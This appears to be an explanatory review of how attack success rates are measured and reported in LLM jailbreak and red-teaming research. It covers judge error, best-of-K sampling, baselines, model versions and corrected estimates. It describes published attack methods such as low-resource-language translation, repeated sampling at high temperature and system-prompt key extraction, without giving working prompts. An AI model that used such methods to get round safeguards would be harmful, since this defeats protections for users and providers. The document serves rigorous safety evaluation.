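# Reporting the limits of evaluation metrics in AI safety and security research

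## What these metrics measure and what it means to state their limits

An evaluation metric is a number that summarises how a system behaved in a test. In research on the safety and security of large language models (programs that generate text in reply to a prompt), the most common metric is the attack success rate (ASR). It is the share of attack goals, usually harmful requests, that a judge marks as achieved. Researchers use it in red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and especially in work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an ASR.

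The judge can be a person, a simple rule, a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into categories) or another language model. It should apply a success criterion, which defines what counts as a successful attack. A judge may apply the criterion badly, and a paper may never state it.

### From a harmful request to a published claim

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium of companies and universities that develops shared tests for AI systems, shows how researchers usually get from test requests to a claim. The researchers started with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. They sent each request to eight target models, first in its plain form and then rewritten using known jailbreak attacks. The results cover eleven attacks and omit a twelfth because of a fault in the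 judge.

The judge was a group of language models that scored each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" is the degree to which a response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" is the degree to which it helps someone carry the behaviour out. Under the success criterion, a 2 on either scale made the response a violation for nine of the hazards, but only enablement counted for privacy and sexual content.

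Eight models each answered 264 plain requests, and the judge marked 234 of the 2,112 responses (11.08%) as violations. Under attack, the share rose to 18.65%. Maple and colleagues conclude from this difference of 7.57 percentage points that jailbreaks can degrade a system's safety. However, three of the eight models produced a smaller share of violations under attack than without it. Those models may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or given disguised answers that the judge could not read. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and only the first would make the models meaningfully safer.

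The sequence is standard. *HarmBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, also starts with a list of harmful behaviours, turns them into test prompts, collects model responses and passes those to a classifier. Its developers checked the classifier against responses labelled by hand.

The 18.65% is an observed number, but researchers want to know how often such attacks would succeed on requests of this sort if a perfect judge applied the criterion. Statisticians call the quantity researchers want to know the estimand, and the observed number an estimate of it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) define the estimand behind an ASR by the success criterion, the population of requests that the test set represents, the conditions of the attack (such as the attacker's knowledge and resources), and the rule for combining attempts into one result per goal.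 If any of these changes, the estimand changes too, although the label "ASR" stays the same.

The rule for combining attempts can greatly change the reported ASR. A one-shot ASR counts one response per goal. A best-of-K ASR, which some papers call Top-1, counts a goal as achieved if any of K responses succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^K (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). With *p* at 1%, the one-shot rate is 1% and the best-of-90 rate is about 60%, even though the attack is no more likely to succeed on any single attempt.

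### The rates in one table

Suppose that an attack yields one response to each of 100 requests, the size of the test set in *JailbreakBench* (2024), and that experts have established which responses meet the success criterion. The numbers below are invented.

| | Judge marks success | Judge marks failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Real failure | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

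The ASR is 24%, because the judge marks 24 of the 100 responses as successes. The true success rate is 20%. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes (16 of 20, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of real failures that it marks as successes (8 of 80, or 10%). Precision is the share of marked successes that are real (16 of 24, or 67%).

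Chouldechova and colleagues connect these quantities in a formula for the one-shot case. If α is the true success rate, then

expected ASR = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

In the table this is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Precision falls quickly when real successes are rare, even if the judge seldom raises a false alarm. Wan and colleagues had one person label 1,040 responses, of which 48 counted as successes. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases missed 7 of the 48 and added 27 that the human labels did not support. That is a false positive rate of under 3%, yet the precision is only 60%. OpenAI's moderation classifier missed 35 of the 48 and added 45. Its ASR was 5.6%, not far from the 4.6% in the human labels, because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. A plausible ASR can therefore come from a judge that overlooks most of the real successes.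 (Wan and colleagues treat their labels as a reference point and not as the truth, since another annotator might have decided some cases differently.)

The search for refusal phrases also illustrates a proxy measure, a quantity measured in place of the one the claim is about, because it uses the absence of a refusal as a stand-in for harmful help. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attacks had an average ASR of 96.0% across three models when scored by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when scored by a language-model judge that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read the 50 selected responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it. Nobody validated the judge against independent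 labels, so the 2.7% is unverified, but the 96.0% clearly does not measure how often the attacks obtained harmful help.

The 96.0% figure lacks measurement validity, the extent to which a number measures what it is said to measure. A metric can be precisely defined and still lack it. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a study that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two judges would agree on every case, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

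### Random error and bias

An attack success rate (ASR) can differ by chance from the quantity it is meant to estimate. A different sample of requests would have given a somewhat different result, and so would a second run, because a language model's output is usually partly random. More data reduces this random error but does not reduce bias, which is error that pushes the result in the same direction each time.

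When the judge in the table scores 100 responses, a conventional 95% confidence interval around the ASR of 24% runs from about 16% to 32%, which happens to include the true rate of 20%. With 10,000 responses, the interval shrinks to roughly 23% to 25% and excludes the true rate. Confidence intervals and significance tests account only for random error, so a paper can report both correctly and still be wrong about its estimand. Bias can come from an unreliable judge, a test set that leaves out the difficult requests, or a criterion that counts the wrong thing.

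### Three levels of claim

How much these limits matter depends on the claim a paper makes. Chouldechova and colleagues use the example of a new attack that scores 0.65 and an older one that scores 0.40 on the same system. "The new attack scored higher in our test" is a descriptive claim. It reports only how this judge marked this system's responses to these requests, so judge error cannot make it false.

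"The new attack would score higher on requests like these" is an inferential claim because it generalizes from the sample to a population. If each attack had been tested on 100 requests, a gap of 25 points would be more than three times its standard error, so chance would be a poor explanation. The claim would still need a test set that represents the population, and few test sets are random samples. Maple and colleagues caution that their requests are not a random sample of each hazard.

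"The new attack is better" is an evaluative claim. It requires everything the inferential claim does, plus an estimand that captures what "better" means. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one survive for three years. Whether the new treatment is better may also depend on its side effects and price. For attacks, the equivalents include the number of attempts, the amount of computing used and whether the responses would have helped anyone do harm. Much of the trouble with ASRs comes from papers that make evaluative claims when their evidence supports only descriptive ones.

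### Four responses to a weakness

Researchers who suspect that their judge marks some incoherent responses as successes can hedge, disclose the weakness, measure it or narrow their claim.

To hedge is to soften the wording, as in "our attack *may* be more effective". A hedge signals uncertainty without naming its cause, so a reader cannot tell whether to worry about the judge, the sample or something else. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which rewrites research papers in more and less confident styles, distinguishes the confidence a sentence expresses from the substantive strength of its claim. In one rewrite, a task that "is challenging" becomes one that "appears challenging", while the scope of the claim and the evidence for it stay the same.

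Disclosing a limitation means writing a limitation statement, which tells readers what weakens the evidence and which claims it affects. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) defines limitations as drawbacks in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. One researcher interviewed for the paper described a limitation as anything that would "put an asterisk on our conclusion". A useful statement about the suspect judge would be that it sometimes counts incoherent text as success, which probably inflates the scores of attacks that produce a lot of such text. Readers would then know the cause and likely direction of the error, but not its size.

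Researchers can measure the size of a judge's error by having people label a sample of responses and comparing those labels with the judge's verdicts. Maple and colleagues did this with 859 responses and reported that their judge missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses. These error rates cannot have held for the benchmark as a whole. By the formula above, a judge with these error rates would flag at least 37.9% of all responses, but the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%. Using the sample's error rates to correct that figure would give a negative success rate.

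Nguyen and colleagues narrow their results by claiming less. They did not repeat their full experiment, so they report the rates they observed without claiming that the differences are statistically significant. Their judges disagreed about which attack was strongest but agreed on which model was most vulnerable, so the researchers limit their claim about reversed rankings to the rankings of attacks.

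Hedging and narrowing are easy to confuse because both make a paper sound more modest, but only narrowing reduces the range of cases a claim covers. The hedged claim "our attack may be more effective" still covers every model and every request. "Our attack scored higher on these 50 requests under this judge" is limited to what was tested, so it needs no "may". Papers can also combine the four, and a measured error is often the best guide to how much to narrow a claim.

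### How conferences review papers

Authors make these choices with reviewers in mind. Much of the research on AI safety and security appears at conferences, where several researchers review each submission, usually without knowing who wrote it. They describe its strengths and weaknesses and score it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues modelled a review form on those of major AI conferences, with marks from 1 to 4 for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity and an overall rating from 1 to 10. The authors answer in a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper and may revise their reviews, and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers, then makes a recommendation. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest AI conferences, allowed five days for the rebuttal and two more weeks for discussion. AISTATS (2025), a conference on machine learning and statistics, set out the same order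 of steps. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a pilot in which area chairs list the critical concerns before the authors reply.

Reviewers' early impressions matter in this system. NeurIPS tells its reviewers that chairs rarely overrule a unanimous assessment. CoRL, a robot-learning conference, says in its *instruction for reviews* that a paper without a single score of "weak accept" or better can be rejected before any rebuttal, so its authors may never get to correct a misreading. ICLR, another large AI conference, posts its reviews publicly, including those of rejected papers. Security conferences follow a broadly similar sequence but mostly keep their reviews confidential.

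### Why the matter is disputed

Researchers disagree about what it means when two judges give different ASRs. One response is to have everyone use the same judge, as *HarmBench* did. Chouldechova and colleagues object that a shared judge can still make more mistakes on one model than on another, which would give equally safe models different scores. Wan and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement between judges to error and some to different ideas of harm. Of the 76 papers they reviewed, 23 did not define harmfulness. In their tests, one judge rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3 and another rated it as less vulnerable, while human labels showed little difference between the two models.

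An author who admits such problems gives reviewers a reason to doubt the paper. NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers whether authors are "careful and honest" about the strengths and weaknesses of their work, which should favour authors who disclose problems. But more than half of the researchers in Smith and colleagues' study raised the concern that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely, and one believed that reviewers reject papers for mentioning too few limitations and for mentioning too many.

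## What a paper must state about how successes were counted

An attack success rate (ASR) would be easy to misread even if the judge never made a mistake. It also depends on which requests the researchers chose, how many attempts they allowed, how they combined the results of those attempts, and which version of the model they attacked.

A NeurIPS 2025 position paper by Chouldechova and colleagues sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). "Conceptual coherence" requires that the estimands, the quantities the ASRs are meant to estimate, be worth comparing. "Measurement validity" requires that each ASR be a good measurement of its own estimand. To illustrate a failure of coherence, the paper alters its medical trial example to compare three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Enrolling more patients would not help, because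 the trial would only estimate two different quantities more precisely.

They group three of the elements that define an estimand into a threat model: the success criterion, the population of requests and the conditions of the attack. The term comes from computer security, where it means a description of what an attacker wants and can do. They imagine the criterion as an oracle that gives the correct verdict on any response. The conditions include whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target model itself or only on a different one. Researchers cannot directly access the oracle or the whole population, so they substitute a judge and a test set. The remaining element is the aggregation rule, which specifies how to combine attempts.

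### Whether the requests are harmful

Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. They wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that large providers prohibit. Even without a jailbreak, the attack success rate was 31% on the most resistant model and 52% on the least resistant, and it reached 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to check whether the models were really that unsafe. One request in the adult content category was a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering it would not violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading.

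They then checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including producing campaign materials aimed at particular groups. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy in one case, arguably violate it in seven, and clearly not violate it in two. Much of the problem was the wording. Many of the requests began with "Can you", so a model could reply that it was able to help, or ask which campaign the user meant, without producing anything prohibited.

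Chu and colleagues singled out this category because its ASR was the highest on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 0.80, even though OpenAI explicitly bans it. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. Other readers of the policy might judge the seven borderline cases differently than they did, but a test in which only one request in ten clearly violates the policy cannot show how often a model breaks the rules.

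Comparisons between categories can also be flawed because the requests in one may be harder to refuse than those in another. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. Comparing the categories would make sense if both sets of requests came from real users of a deployed system, since the rates would then describe how often it complies with each kind of request in practice. A paper therefore has to state where its requests came from, how the researchers selected them, and which policy or definition makes them harmful.

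### One response against the best of 392

The position paper's main case is about a method called Generation Exploitation. Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method and compared it with an established attack, GCG, on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

The GCG result comes from one response per request. The Generation Exploitation result comes from eight responses under each of 49 generation settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the output is), or 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge evaluated that one. GCG's 0.31 therefore estimates how often a single response succeeds, and Generation Exploitation's 0.89 estimates, to a close approximation, how often at least one of 392 does.

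The best-of-K formula shows the size of this advantage. If each of K independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^K. With *p* = 0.01 and K = 392, the chance of at least one success is about 0.98. The table gives the result for other values.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
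|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |

The two published rates therefore cannot show which attack is better. If the attack with one response had scored higher than the attack with 392, it would also have scored higher with equal numbers, because extra attempts can only raise a best-of-K rate. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. GCG produces a new version of its prompt at each of 500 steps, so researchers could count a success if any of 392 of those versions worked.

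Nguyen and colleagues note that the formula need not hold for attacks that adapt to earlier responses, because their attempts are not independent. The formula also applies to one request at a time, so inserting the average rate for a whole test set can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that the one-shot ASR on 100 requests is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance of success, the expected best-of-392 rate is 98%, but if one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, it is still 1%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by describing the unknown chance of success with a probability distribution instead of a single value.

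Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread when they reran the experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests succeeded less often, but fewer had almost no chance of success, and a small chance on each attempt adds up to a large one over many attempts. The researchers conclude that the high ASR came from combining random output with many attempts, and that the settings themselves had little effect. The pattern was less clear on the 7-billion-parameter model, where the one-shot rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

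### The baseline an attack has to beat

If repetition alone raises the ASR, an attack that gets K attempts should have to beat the plain request repeated K times. Chu and colleagues gave their attacks about 50 attempts per request but gave the plain requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a very high temperature of 2.0, and measured a best-of-50 ASR of 0.83.

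The best attack on that model in the published study scored 0.88 (± 0.04), and most of the others scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues do not compare 0.83 with 0.88 directly because their judge was different from the one in the published study. They expect the two judges to agree on most responses but did not test this. Both scores also come from the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, many of which a model could answer harmlessly. The experiment shows that a single response is too weak a baseline for a best-of-50 attack, but not that sophisticated attacks add nothing.

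Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent 50 plain requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. With one response per request, none succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% under a search for refusal phrases, 50% under a language-model judge, and about 42% under an informal reading by hand. Some responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request, so part of the increase may come from judge error, which has more chances to occur with more responses. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting two baselines for the plain request, one with a single response and one with as many responses as the attack receives.

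Best-of-K can still be a useful metric. People who want a harmful answer can ask again, so Nguyen and colleagues argue that a single refusal is poor evidence of safety. But He, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair ASR* that providers limit how many requests a user can send and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. The right K depends on the kind of attacker being studied, so authors should state K and justify it.

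### Budgets and rules for combining attempts

Reporting the ASR at only one K can also give a misleading ranking. He et al. found that one method had a higher ASR than another with five calls to the target model (60.5% against 43.5%) but a lower one with 100 calls (91.5% against 96.0%). Plotting the ASR at every budget up to the maximum would show this crossover.

Nguyen and colleagues also saw a ranking reverse. One attack led another by 64% to 32% under the original settings but trailed it by 16% to 66% under revised settings that allowed each at most five responses. The revision also cut the first attack from five separate searches to one, so the experiment cannot show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses. Attacks allowed the same number of responses can still use different amounts of compute, since some also make many calls to other models to write or score their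 prompts.

A metric's name may not show how it combines attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" can mean the share of goals for which at least one attack prompt worked in one paper, and the ASR of the single prompt template that worked best overall in another. Suppose that each of three templates succeeds on a different 30 of 100 requests. The ASR is 90% under the first definition and 30% under the second. If the researchers chose the best template using the same 100 requests, the 30% will tend to be too high for new requests, because that template may have done well partly by luck.

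Repeating an evaluation can lower or raise an attack's measured success rate (ASR), depending on the rule for counting successes. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a rule that filters out prompts that succeeded only by chance, so the ASR of the same attack can fall sharply as the number of evaluations rises from one to ten. As an extreme example of how much rules can differ, if each response independently has a 50% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 99.9% of the time, but all ten will succeed only 0.1% of the time.

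### The model behind the name

One model name often covers several versions. Providers update the models they host, sometimes without changing the name, and open models circulate in quantized form, with their internal numbers stored in fewer bits so that they run on cheaper hardware. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested how much the version can matter. They put a secret key in a model's instructions, told the model to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 types of attack. An attempt counted as a success if the key appeared in the response, which left little room for judge error.

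Two dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo had attack success rates of 4.63% and 16.11%. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either. With 1,000 attempts per version, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 9.56% and 8.05%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Quantization had larger and less predictable effects. Evertz and colleagues tested models from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke, at several levels of quantization:

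| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.52% | 15.49% | 18.21% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.35% | 58.16% | 19.39% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.61% | 4.02% | 6.14% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.88% | 29.59% | 11.22% |

CodeLlama was far more vulnerable at 2 bits than without quantization, but the Ollama version of Llama 2 was less vulnerable. The number of bits alone did not determine the ASR, since the 4-bit versions of CodeLlama from the two sources scored 15% and 58%. Evertz and colleagues present these results as illustrations and do not claim that the effects would be the same size elsewhere, but the results show that a reader who knows only the name "CodeLlama 7B" cannot interpret its ASR.

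They recommend that authors state the model's exact version identifier and how and on what date they accessed it. For open models, authors should add the repository, the commit (the identifier of one saved state of the files) and the quantization level. Missing version details were the most common problem in their survey of 72 papers.

Even if a paper gives full details, others may not get identical output. Chouldechova and colleagues set the model to always choose the most probable next word, but the same request still sometimes produced slightly different responses. They suspect the cause was low-precision arithmetic or splitting the model across several processors.

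### What a confidence interval covers

If an attack succeeds on 65 of 100 requests, its attack success rate (ASR) is 0.65, with a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100), or about 0.048. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about ± 0.09, so the 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.74. With 1,000 requests at the same rate, the margin would be about ± 0.03.

This formula is unreliable for success rates near 0 or 1. For an attack that never succeeds in 100 requests, it gives a margin of zero, as if the researchers had proved that the attack cannot work. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0 to about 3.7% in that case. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a Wilson interval with each success rate, such as 1.79% to 3.38% for a rate of 2.47%.

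The interval does not cover bias in how the researchers selected the requests, and it assumes that the requests are independent. Near-duplicates make the interval too narrow, because ten versions of one request provide little more information than one. Nguyen and colleagues used a set from which earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates.

Sampling more responses per request does not make up for having few requests. A study that samples 50 responses to each of 100 requests has 5,000 responses, but its best-of-50 ASR is calculated from 100 results, one per request. Using 5,000 as the sample size would make the confidence interval about seven times too narrow.

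The interval can also leave out some of the randomness in the experiment. Some attacks search for one prompt, partly at random, and use it on every request. Running the search again might produce a better or worse prompt, which would shift all 100 results together. Researchers can measure that variation only by repeating the whole procedure, including the search.

An interval also can't show that two rates estimate different quantities. On 100 requests, the intervals around 0.89 and 0.31 would be far apart, which would make the mismatched comparison look sound.

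### When no rate is needed

Many red teamers could reply that they want to show that a failure exists so that somebody can fix it, and that this takes only one example, not a measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. They call such work an "existence proof" and limit their argument to studies that produce rates someone might compare.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the security firm APIsec, explains that one reproduced example nearly settles whether a model can produce a certain output at all, provided that a false alarm is unlikely. When the failure is rare, a test that finds no failures gives little evidence on that question, however many prompts it contains.

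A test that finds no failures can still provide evidence about how common failures are. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts with no harmful responses. That result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate of harm is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the test can barely distinguish between those two lower rates.

A paper that offers only an existence proof still has to state the success criterion and the exact version of the model, and someone should check the response by hand and reproduce it. It does not need a denominator or a matched baseline unless it also claims that its attack is stronger than another or that one model is more vulnerable than another, because those are claims about rates.

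### What a results table should carry

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and that the released code often leaves out the calculation. Most of the missing facts fit in a table or its caption. The items below draw on the recommendations of Chouldechova, Nguyen, Evertz and their colleagues, and the example entries are invented.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Requests | 100 requests, ten for each of ten categories in a named and dated policy; full list in the appendix |
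| Success criterion and judge | Specific, usable help with the request; judge version, instructions and error rates in the appendix |
| Model | Version identifier, access method and date; commit and quantization for open models |
| Settings | System prompt in the appendix; temperature 0.8; at most 512 tokens (word fragments) per response |
| Attempts | Up to 50 responses per request, stopping at the first success |
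| Aggregation rule | A request counts if any response succeeds |
| Other costs | On average, 12 calls per request to a second model that rewrites prompts |
| Result | 65 of 100 (95% Wilson interval: 55% to 74%) |
| Baselines | Plain request: 4 of 100 with one response, 41 of 100 with up to 50 |
| Repetition | Whole procedure run three times: 65, 61 and 68 of 100 |

Authors should also save the outcome of every attempt in order. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse. With a complete record, a reader could calculate the ASR for any smaller number of attempts and compare it with the ASR in a paper that used a different K.

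## How judge errors distort a success rate and how to report them

An attack success rate (ASR) is based on a judge's verdicts, so the judge's errors can make it misleading even when a paper fully describes its requests, attempts and model versions. Researchers who measure how often the judge labels failures as successes, and successes as failures, can use those error rates to estimate the true success rate. The estimate is better when the judge separates successes from failures well and when people have labelled more responses.

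### Equal accuracy, different success rates

The formula from Chouldechova and colleagues adds the successes that the judge catches to the failures that it wrongly marks. If α is the true success rate, and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates, then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use it to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look more dangerous. In their example, half of the responses from each system are real successes, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the expected ASR is 0.46 for one system (call it A) and 0.60 for the other (B). Only one pair of error rates per system fits these figures. The judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on A, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on B:

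A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

On A the judge mostly misses successes, which lowers the measured attack success rate, and on B it mostly counts failures as successes, which raises it. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts both kinds of error together.

### Two ways to correct a success rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate in terms of three quantities that researchers can measure:

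α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For A, this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

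A simpler correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision. It gives a different answer:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| ASR × precision | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the measured success rate by precision removes the false positives but does not add back the successes the judge missed. The result equals TPR × α, so it is too low unless the judge catches every success. Here, it still ranks B as more vulnerable than A. Dividing the result by the TPR restores the missing successes (0.38 / 0.76 = 0.5).

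With B's error rates, precision also falls from 0.75 when half of the responses succeed to 0.25 when 10% do. Precision measured on one attack therefore can't be applied to another that succeeds more or less often. TPR and FPR are easier to carry over, but only if the judge's chance of making a mistake depends solely on whether the response is a real success.

### When the correction breaks down

The denominator, TPR − FPR, measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. If the two rates are equal, the judge labels failures as successes as often as it does real successes, so the ASR is the same whatever the true success rate, and the correction divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a nonzero denominator, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that the TPR is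 higher than the FPR.

When a judge is only slightly better than chance, small errors in the ASR become large errors in the corrected rate. If the ASR is off by 0.03, the corrected rate is off by 0.05 when the gap between TPR and FPR is 0.6, but by 0.30 when the gap is 0.1. Errors in the measured TPR and FPR are magnified in the same way.

The corrected rate can even be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which audits whether language models recommend items missing from a catalogue, estimated one of its judge's error rates on a film catalogue from only three labelled items. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero. Authors can round a negative rate up to zero, but they should say so, because a negative value is a sign that the error rates are wrong or too uncertain to use.

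*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer-service-style agents, concludes that a near-zero ASR gives little information about the true rate when the judge misses most successes. Suppose a judge catches 6% of successes and never raises a false alarm. If an attack's true success rate is 20%, there is still a 30% chance that the judge marks no successes in 100 independent responses.

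### The error rates need their own margins

Researchers estimate the TPR and FPR from a limited number of human labels, so a confidence interval for the corrected rate has to include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues start from this formula, to which they add small adjustments for limited data:

(standard error)² = [ASR(1 − ASR)/*n* + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

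Here *n* is the number of responses the judge scored, *m*₀ is the number of labelled real failures, and *m*₁ is the number of labelled real successes.

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 responses from system B and people label a separate set of 50 successes and 50 failures. An ordinary 95% interval around the ASR of 0.60 runs from 0.57 to 0.63, which excludes the true rate of 0.50. The corrected estimate is 0.50, with an interval from about 0.36 to 0.64. Scoring a million responses would barely narrow the corrected interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels. With 500 labels, split evenly between successes and failures, it would run from about 0.42 to 0.58.

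Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide. The example is favourable because the ASR and the FPR are both 0.3, so the corrected rate is zero, and the interval is cut off at zero because a success rate can't be negative. By the formula above, with the same judge error rates and 200 labels, the interval for a true success rate of 0.5 would be about 0.18 wide.

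The formula also shows which labels are most useful. When successes are rare, (1 − α)² is close to 1 and α² is close to 0, so uncertainty about the FPR matters far more than uncertainty about the TPR. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten responses of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds.

Resampling is an alternative to the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a language-model judge to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper make the same point. The judge correctly classified 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs. To get an interval for the corrected share of matches, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for both error rates.

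The corrected rate depends on additional assumptions, so it shouldn't replace the observed rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, presents the observed violation rate as its main result and the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis.

### Error rates borrowed from another system

Measuring the judge once and using the same error rates for every system reduces the labelling needed, but it can make comparisons between systems less accurate. In the example of A and B, the average TPR is 0.83 and the average FPR is 0.23. Correcting both ASRs with these averages gives 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B. The correction widens the gap between the two systems from 0.14 to 0.23, even though they are equally vulnerable.

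Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in a test of biology knowledge. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The judge was much worse at separating right from wrong answers for the more accurate model, where the gap between TPR and FPR was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the other. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but widened the interval to between 64 points behind and 53 points ahead.

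An alternative, prediction-powered inference, did better. It starts with the success rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by comparing how often the judge marks responses as successes in that sample and in the full set. Because it does not divide by TPR − FPR, a weak judge distorts the result less. In Fiedler's biology test it identified the better model, though it put the lead at 14.9 points, about three times too high. It also needs labelled responses from each model, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when the labelled responses differ systematically from the rest. Fiedler's test measured correct answers rather than harmful ones, but the arithmetic is the same.

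Checking that the judge's error rates look similar for both models can miss differences that distort the comparison. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no statistically clear difference in how well the judge separated right from wrong answers for the two models, whose true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. Using the same error rates for both models still produced a false gap of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

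### Earlier checks on judges

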